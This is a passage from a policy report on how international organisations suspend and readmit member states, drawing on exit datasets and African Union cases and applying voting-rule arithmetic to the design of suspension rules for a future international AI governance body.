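Most of the systematic evidence comes from two political scientists, Inken von Borzyskowski of Oxford and Felicity Vabulas of Pepperdine. In *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (2026), they report 488 exits between 1914 and 2022, of which 387 were withdrawals and 101 were suspensions (including the few permanent expulsions). They searched for cases across 198 countries and 534 organisations, mainly in news archives, and added to them from the organisations' own records.

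Almost 70 percent of the suspensions followed political backsliding, such as a coup, a badly flawed election or a sharp decline in human rights. But most governments that backslide keep their membership. *The Punishment Phase* (2014), an early conference paper, counted between 55 and 105 instances of backsliding a year from 1980 to 2007, only about two of which led to a suspension. *Who Is Punished?* (Donno 2010) also found that regional organisations enforced democratic norms unevenly, even in democratic regions.

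Power helps to explain which states avoid suspension. The 2014 paper found only weak signs of this, but in their later work von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found that states were significantly less likely to be suspended if they had oil, a strong economy or an alliance with a regional power. In a summary of their data for 1980 to 2010, they also report that voting rules and the size of an organisation create veto points, which make suspension less likely.

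There is less evidence on how long suspensions last. *When States Misbehave* (Hardt and Sasley, 2018) lists the dates of suspensions by the African Union, which mostly suspends members after coups. The table shows its first eight cases.

| State | Suspended | Readmitted | Approximate length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ivory Coast | December 2010 | April 2011 | 4 months |
| Mali | March 2012 | October 2012 | 7 months |
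| Mauritania | August 2008 | July 2009 | 11 months |
| Niger | February 2010 | March 2011 | 13 months |
| Mauritania | August 2005 | April 2007 | 20 months |
| Guinea | December 2008 | December 2010 | 23 months |
| Guinea-Bissau | April 2012 | June 2014 | 26 months |
| Madagascar | March 2009 | January 2014 | 58 months |

The median is about 17 months. Across all organisations, almost 80 percent of suspended states eventually return, compared with half of those that withdraw. The other suspended states include some that were still suspended and some that left for good. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas do not publish a separate rate for suspended states that later withdraw.

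The return rate probably understates how harsh suspension is, because a state that leaves to avoid suspension counts as a withdrawal. Greece left the Council of Europe in 1969 before the members could vote on suspending it, and rejoined in 1974 after its military government fell. The Maldives left the Commonwealth in 2016 after a warning. A state that returns after one suspension may also respond differently to a later one. Mali returned to the African Union within seven months in 2012, but after a later round of coups and suspensions it left the West African bloc ECOWAS with Burkina Faso and Niger, and the three formed their own alliance.

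The return rate also doesn't measure how often suspensions succeed, since organisations sometimes readmit states that have changed very little. The Arab League suspended Syria in 2011 over its violent crackdown on protesters and readmitted it in 2023, although Syria had not made the reforms the League wanted.

In a 2024 conference draft, *The Reputational Consequences of IO Membership Suspension for Democratic Backsliding*, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas tried to measure how suspension affects a state's reputation. They used a commercial index that rates countries' political risk from 0 to 100, with higher scores for safer countries, and compared each country with itself between 1984 and 2017. They also controlled for the offence, such as a coup, to separate the effect of suspension from the damage the offence itself did. Suspension was associated with a drop of 2.7 points, or 18 percent of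 a standard deviation. It was also associated with a drop of 0.28 points on a narrower, 12-point rating of the risk to investors.

These effects are small and may be overstated. The index awards points for keeping the military out of politics and for democratic accountability, so a coup lowers the score directly. The researchers controlled for whether an offence occurred but not for how serious it was, and the 2014 paper found that organisations are more likely to suspend the worst offenders. Some of the 2.7 points may therefore reflect the coup rather than the suspension. The fall in the investor rating is less open to this objection, but it was no longer statistically significant when the researchers allowed for the kinds of state that commit such offences.

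The draft also reports that suspended states were more likely to face later sanctions from the UN Security Council and others. But it found no improvement in democracy, no earlier elections and no effect on civil war. Human rights were worse during suspensions, probably because conditions in those countries were already deteriorating. The average suspension for backsliding therefore seems to do little to change a state's conduct.

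The researchers treat a government's protests as further evidence that suspension hurts, because a government that did not care would not object. This evidence is weak, because officials can protest at little political risk. When the Commonwealth suspended Pakistan after its 1999 coup, the head of the country's secret service called the decision biased towards India, which can't have lost him much support at home.

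Much less is known about whether suspension protects the organisation. In Duck of Minerva's *6+1 Questions* (2026), von Borzyskowski and Vabulas say they wish they could have studied how exits affect an organisation's legitimacy and how it adapts. They did study survival in *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?* (2024), where they doubt that withdrawals generally lead to an organisation's death, although losing a founding member raises the risk. But survival is a low standard, since ICES survived without Russia and still lost the cod assessment.

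### How far this applies to technical bodies

The figures mostly cover regional political organisations punishing coups. Hardt and Sasley compared five regional bodies for the period 1991 to 2014. The African Union and its predecessor made ten of the 13 suspensions, the Arab League two and the Organization of American States one. The European Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations made none.

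A coup is easier to put right than most of the offences in this report, because it happens on a particular day and an election can more or less undo it. Apartheid and the invasion of Ukraine had no such simple remedy, which may be why suspensions over them have lasted longer. The WMO suspended South Africa for 19 years, and the WHO withheld the country's vote for 30. If technical bodies suspend members mainly over wars and systems of government, they should not expect most of them back within two years.

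The damage to reputation may not carry over to technical bodies either. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found it in suspensions from organisations made up largely of democracies, and among countries with below-median income per person. Universal technical bodies have many undemocratic members, and Israel and Russia are not below that median. The dataset includes some suspensions from global organisations such as the UPU, the WMO and ICAO. The estimated effects became slightly stronger when the researchers left out global and transregional organisations, which is weak evidence that suspension from those organisations does less damage. The FATF falls outside their definition because it has no founding treaty, and their data end before it suspended Russia.

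The findings about power and voting rules should apply more widely, because they do not depend on the kind of offence. The United States shielded Israel at the IAEA much as regional powers shield their allies, and the two-thirds rule made this easier. States can also leave a technical body to avoid humiliation, as North Korea did when it left the IAEA after losing only its non-medical assistance.

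### Why the effect is hard to isolate

Researchers have few comparable cases to study, with 101 suspensions in more than 80 years. The 2014 paper found that a state that had already been suspended and readmitted was 29 percentage points more likely to be suspended if it backslid again, but only two countries in the sample had such a history.

Suspensions also tend to come with other penalties. In April 2012 the African Union, ECOWAS and the organisation of French-speaking countries suspended Guinea-Bissau, and in May the Security Council imposed sanctions. The African Union readmitted it two years later. Even a perfect record of events could not show how much each measure contributed to the outcome.

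The same problem affects the finding that suspension leads to sanctions. The 2024 draft cites South Africa as an example, which came under UN sanctions in 1977 after the UPU had excluded it. It is hard to believe that the postal union's decision prompted the Security Council to act. Both bodies were responding to apartheid, and the UPU acted first.

Threats create a different bias, because when a threat works, the members never vote and the case does not appear in a list of suspensions. Turkey, one of the clearest successes in this report, would be missing from such a list because it passed the law the FATF wanted shortly before its suspension was due to begin in 2013.

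Suppose a body threatens to suspend 20 members. Twelve change their conduct, and the body suspends the other eight, one of which later changes its conduct too. A researcher who counts only suspensions will find one success in eight. Counting the threats as well gives 13 successes in 20, although some of the 12 might have changed their conduct without a threat. Researchers can look for threats in news reports, but they will miss those that diplomats make in private.

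### Four ways to end a suspension

Fixed conditions suit a body that wants to change a state's conduct, because the government then knows what it has to do. In 2021 ECOWAS told Guinea that its suspension would last until the country returned to constitutional order and the army released Alpha Condé, the president it had overthrown. Anyone could check whether Condé was free, but the return to constitutional order was more open to dispute. Governments often try to satisfy such a condition by publishing an election timetable or appointing a transitional government, so the body also needs to decide who judges compliance.

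Conditions for lifting a suspension work badly when the offence is already over. A state cannot undo an air raid, so the members have to ask it to do something else, such as promise not to repeat the raid or accept inspections.

Periodic review is better suited to protecting the body's work, because the risk from a member can change. A government that might leak confidential papers during a war may no longer pose that risk once the war ends. But a review obliges members only to discuss the suspension. If they cannot agree, the outcome depends on the body's rules, and at the FATF the suspension continues.

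With automatic expiry, the suspension ends on a set date unless the members renew it. This suits a suspension meant to condemn or deter a completed act, since the penalty can have a fixed length, like a prison sentence. A rejection of credentials already works this way. But a government can wait for the date without changing its conduct, and its allies need only block renewal.

Like the council elections at ICAO and the IMO, a fresh vote lets a state return without members having to agree that it has reformed, but it gives the state no conditions to meet. Russia also tried to return to the UN Human Rights Council through an election in October 2023, 18 months after its suspension, but lost to Bulgaria and Albania, according to CEPA's *Russia cares about UN rights council so should we*.

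Whichever method a body chooses, the suspended state may not want to come back. The Organization of American States lifted Cuba's suspension in 2009 after 47 years, and Cuba said it had no interest in rejoining.

### How one member can keep a suspension in force

The majority needed to end a suspension can matter more than the one needed to impose it. For example, a body with 31 members might suspend one of them by the minimum two-thirds vote, with 20 of the other members in favour and 10 against. The table shows how many of the 20 supporters would have to change their minds to end the suspension if the 10 opponents did not change theirs.

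| Rule for ending the suspension | Votes needed | Supporters who must change their minds |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic expiry unless two-thirds renew it | 20 to renew | 1 |
| Simple majority to restore | 16 to restore | 6 |
| Two-thirds majority to restore | 20 to restore | 10 |
| Consensus to restore | No objection from any of the 30 | 20 |

If lifting the suspension required consensus, it would continue even if 19 of its 20 supporters changed their minds. Twenty-nine governments would then want the state back, but the remaining one could keep it out indefinitely. That government could also demand a concession in return for its consent, perhaps in an unrelated border dispute.

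This can happen even when nearly every government is satisfied. If each of the 30 governments had a 95 percent chance of agreeing to restoration, and they decided independently, the chance that all would agree is 0.95 to the 30th power, or about 21 percent. Real governments consult one another, which could improve those odds, but the odds fall to zero if one government hostile to the suspended state is determined to refuse.

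Consensus has the opposite effect if members need it to renew a suspension rather than end it. A single friend of the suspended state can then block renewal, and the suspension expires even if the other 29 governments want to continue it.

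## Writing suspension rules for an international AI body

Governments have not yet created an AI body with inspectors like the IAEA's or the reach of the FATF. The founders of such a body could therefore settle in advance what the IAEA and the FATF left open, such as what conduct justifies suspension and how a suspended member returns. Few proposals address these questions. The clearest existing rule on losing membership belongs to an AI policy partnership with no binding powers, and the rule may have lapsed in 2024.

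### Certification instead of suspension

In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Trager, Harack and colleagues proposed an International AI Organization modelled on ICAO, the IMO and the FATF. It would certify countries rather than companies. Its assessors would check whether a country had adopted minimum safety standards for advanced AI and could enforce them. Participating governments would refuse to import goods made with AI from uncertified countries, and might also refuse to sell those countries specialised chips.

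A country that neglected the standards would lose its certificate and therefore its access to markets. This resembles a FATF listing more than a suspension, and Trager and colleagues draw that comparison. They also want to keep governments from using the organisation for political ends outside its mandate. But their governance plan has no rule on suspending a member, and it does not specify whether a state that lost its vote would keep its certificate.

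Google DeepMind (2023) described four other possible institutions:

- a commission to assess the risks of advanced AI
- an organisation to set standards and perhaps monitor compliance
- a collaborative to spread access to the technology
- a joint project on safety research

A government suspended from the commission would lose its say in a report, while one suspended from the collaborative could lose access to the technology itself. In 2023, a more pressing problem than suspension was how to give governments a reason to take part at all, which the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary of the same work lists as an open question.

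### A draft treaty from 2025

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, went further and drafted a treaty of 15 articles. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants to halt the development of AI much more capable than people. Their treaty would ban the largest training runs (the computations that produce new AI models). An Executive Council, with only the United States and China as members at first, would run it by consensus.

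If the Council found a violation, it could require extra monitoring, make the state give up AI hardware or call for sanctions. It could also recommend "Protective Actions", which range from sabotage by hackers to military strikes on data centres. The articles on the treaty's organs, disputes and withdrawal give nobody the power to suspend or expel a party. That may be sensible, since an expelled state would be the one the other parties most needed to monitor.

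The consensus rule protects the two leading states, the United States and China, far more than it protects other parties. The Council could not find either of them in violation without that state's agreement, because the draft has no "consensus minus one" rule allowing a decision without the accused state's consent. Other parties have no vote on the Council. The two states could also amend the treaty by themselves, so they could add a suspension clause that no other party had accepted.

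If the Council deadlocked, the accuser could still act, because the draft lets any party take Protective Actions when it has credible evidence. But its options would be its own sanctions and, as a last resort, force. If the Council had the power to suspend members, the two governments could at least argue over suspension, which is less dangerous.

Scher and colleagues make withdrawal much harder than the IAEA does. A departing state must give 12 months' notice, during which it must hand over or disable its large clusters of AI chips and its chip-making equipment. It remains subject to Protective Actions afterwards. The other parties might be able to enforce this against a small country, but they could hardly make the United States or China give up its data centres without risking a war.

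### The rules of existing bodies

The Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) brings governments and experts together to study AI policy. Under GPAI's *Terms of Reference* (2022), it could remove a member in three steps:

1. The Steering Committee or the Executive Council opened a review by a simple majority.
2. The member received written notice and could submit a reply.
3. Ministers ended its membership if two-thirds of them agreed that it had not met its commitments.

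Six governments and six experts sat on the Steering Committee, so if all 12 voted, the experts and one government could open a case. A removed member could reapply, explaining what it had done about the members' concerns.

This procedure was fairer than the IAEA's because it gave the accused member a right to reply and set out how an expelled member could return. However, GPAI could only expel members, whereas the IAEA can only suspend them, so GPAI's ministers had no milder penalty available. The ground for expulsion was also vague. A member had to act consistently with the values behind the OECD's principles on AI, and a determined majority could interpret "values" very broadly.

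In 2024 GPAI merged with the OECD's work on AI. GPAI (2024) provides for decisions by consensus, including on admitting members, and its membership provisions do not mention removal. It is unclear whether the 2022 procedure still applies. If it does not, removal would presumably need consensus too, and the member in question could block it.

GPAI's members are now the European Union and 46 countries, including the United States but not China. OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance* requires new members to "meet and sustain" three conditions, one of which is an active role in advancing responsible AI grounded in human rights, but it names no penalty for a member that stops meeting them. GPAI (2026) welcomed Saudi Arabia and Malta as members. If GPAI later tried to remove a government over human rights, that government would surely ask how Saudi Arabia had qualified.

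A smaller network links national institutes that test advanced AI. The network was founded in November 2024, according to Britain's AI Security Institute. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. In 2025 the members dropped the words "AI Safety Institutes" from the network's name, and Britain became coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

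Members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science met in Seoul in 2026 (UK AISI, 2026). They also produce shared guidance, such as *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The network does not appear to have published terms of reference or any rule on losing membership. A group this small could probably stop inviting a member without one.

Britain also wants a wider agreement on AI. On 30 November 2026 its prime minister, Andy Burnham, said he would use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, the group of major economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact". *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) says governments would agree on human control of AI, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and beneficial use. It does not cover who could join or how a government could lose its place. Britain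 may have good reason to leave this until later, since the talks need both the United States and China, and a debate about expulsion would be a poor way to begin them.

### What an AI body could withhold

An AI body might be able to withhold help, as the IAEA can, and also to restrict a country's trade, as a FATF listing does. The table shows how the harm would differ between a state with leading AI companies and a small state without any.

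| Benefit | Nearest parallel | Cost to a leading AI state | Cost to a small state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test results and expert help | IAEA technical assistance | Low, if it tests its own models | High, if it has no institute of its own |
| Incident reports | Weather observations | Fewer warnings from abroad | Little warning of dangers it cannot detect itself |
| Chips | Return of nuclear equipment | Low if it makes its own, otherwise high | No new large data centres |
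| Market access | FATF blacklisting | High, but its trading partners lose too | Severe |

Expert help would matter most to small states. Trager and colleagues suggest that their organisation could monitor AI companies for governments that cannot afford a regulator. If the organisation withdrew that service from a suspended member, the member might fail its next assessment and lose its certificate, which would turn a mild penalty into a severe one without a vote.

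Members should probably never withhold incident reports from a suspended country. A dangerous fault in a widely used model affects people in every country that uses it, and attackers could exploit the fault in a country that had not received the warning. The IAEA kept helping Iran with reactor safety in 2007 for much the same reason. A suspended government that no longer received reports would also have little reason to send its own.

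An AI body would not own the chips, so it would depend on the governments that control their export. A ban on new sales would also leave a country with the chips it already has. Scher and colleagues mention a more drastic option, which they left out of their draft. Manufacturers could build chips that need regular approval from several governments to keep working. If those governments stopped approving a country's chips, its data centres would shut down, along with any hospitals or banks that relied on them. North Korea left the IAEA after losing far less. A government is unlikely to accept such chips if an ordinary vote on its membership could switch them off.

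Restricting market access would be the body's strongest penalty, especially if every certified country had to write the trade restrictions into its own law. The restrictions would then apply to an uncertified state automatically, unless governments acted together to prevent it. This would help to enforce safety standards, but it would also tempt governments to use certification against each other in unrelated disputes. The founders should therefore keep suspension from affecting certification, much as the FATF suspended Russia without listing it.

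### If a leading AI state left

If the body loses a member, it could also lose much of its force, because its certificates are valuable only while the countries that require them are worth selling to. Trager and colleagues warn that a key state's departure could set off a cascade of other governments dropping their trade restrictions. They think the departure of a few large markets might be enough to cause this.

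The body would also know less about the technology. Many AI rules apply only above a certain amount of computation, and Scher and colleagues would ban training runs of more than 10^24 operations. They cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen by a factor of three each year. At that rate, two years after the rule took effect, developers could use 10^24 operations to train a model as capable as one that needed 9 × 10^24 at the start. The body would have to keep lowering its limit, and it would struggle to judge by how much if the country with the best laboratories had stopped sharing information.

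The financial loss when a member leaves depends on how members share the costs. In 1982 the IAEA stood to lose about a quarter of its budget if the United States left. New members of GPAI pay €20,000 a year. If all 47 members paid the same, losing one would cost GPAI about 2 percent of its dues. Equal shares make it harder for a rich member to threaten the budget, but small countries could not afford an equal share of the cost of an inspectorate. In the draft treaty only Council members pay, so if either the United States or China left, the other would have to cover the whole budget.

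Founders can limit some of the damage by keeping inspections separate from membership. Taiwan, which produces most of the world's AI chips, is not a party to the NPT but accepts IAEA inspectors under an agreement with the Agency and the United States. Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for AI. A state that had left or lost its vote would still have to admit inspectors, although North Korea's case shows that this duty may have little effect in practice.

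### A clause for 45 members

A body of 45 members, about the size of GPAI, could adopt a clause like this:

1. The Assembly may suspend a member that refuses an inspection or withholds an incident report that this agreement requires, and does not put this right within 90 days of a written request.
2. The technical staff report the facts. The member has 30 days to reply and may address the Assembly before it votes.
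3. Suspension requires two-thirds of the votes cast for or against, and at least 23 votes in favour.
4. A suspended member loses its vote, its committee seats and any assistance unrelated to safety. Its duties, its certification and the exchange of incident reports continue.
5. Suspension ends when the technical staff confirm that the member has complied. The Assembly may end it sooner by a simple majority.
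6. The Assembly may reject a delegation's credentials only if they are not genuine or a rival delegation claims the seat.

The first paragraph avoids words like "persistently violated" and "core principles", so members would argue more about facts than about what the words mean. It also rules out suspension over an invasion or a policy like apartheid. Some governments would find that intolerable and could add a ground for suspension that depends on a finding by the UN General Assembly, so the AI body would not have to judge a war itself. They would also have to accept that the Assembly might one day make such a finding about a leading AI state.

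The clause sets a checkable condition, so the suspended state would know how to get its rights back. The simple majority in the fifth paragraph guards against staff who are too slow or too strict. The last paragraph blocks the method that Israel's opponents used in 1982.

If six members abstain, the other 39 votes count, including the accused state's vote against its own suspension. The table compares the two-thirds rule with the alternatives.

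| Rule | Votes needed to suspend | Votes needed to block | Allies the accused needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 20 | 20 | 19 |
| Two-thirds | 26 | 14 | 13 |
| Consensus | No objection | 1 | None, or 1 if its own objection does not count |

On paper each rule treats a leading AI state and a small one alike. In practice a leading state can offer or threaten much more. Say that 28 governments plan to vote for suspension and 11 against, which is enough for two-thirds. The accused could defeat the motion in any of these ways:

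- It persuades three supporters to vote against.
- It persuades four of the abstainers to vote against.
- It persuades six supporters to abstain, which leaves 22 votes in favour, one short of the minimum.

A state that controls chip exports or a large market could probably manage one of these, but a small state would need a powerful ally.

Under a simple majority, 20 governments could suspend a member, although they are fewer than half of the 45. A small state that had quarrelled with a large regional bloc would be at real risk of suspension. A leading state could also lose the vote, but it could threaten to leave and take its information and market with it, so the 20 might never call the vote.

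If suspension required consensus, a leading state would be practically immune, since it could almost always find another government to object even if its own objection did not count. A small state with one loyal ally would be just as safe. Small states without such an ally could be the only members the body ever suspended.

Trager and colleagues also consider weighted voting, which might persuade powerful states to join. Suppose the leading state had ten votes and the other 44 members had one each. If six of the 44 abstained, 48 votes would count, and suspension would take 32. The leading state would need only seven allies to block its own suspension, compared with 13 under equal voting. To suspend a small state, it would need the support of 22 other governments, rather than 25 under equal voting. The small state would need 16 allies to block the move.
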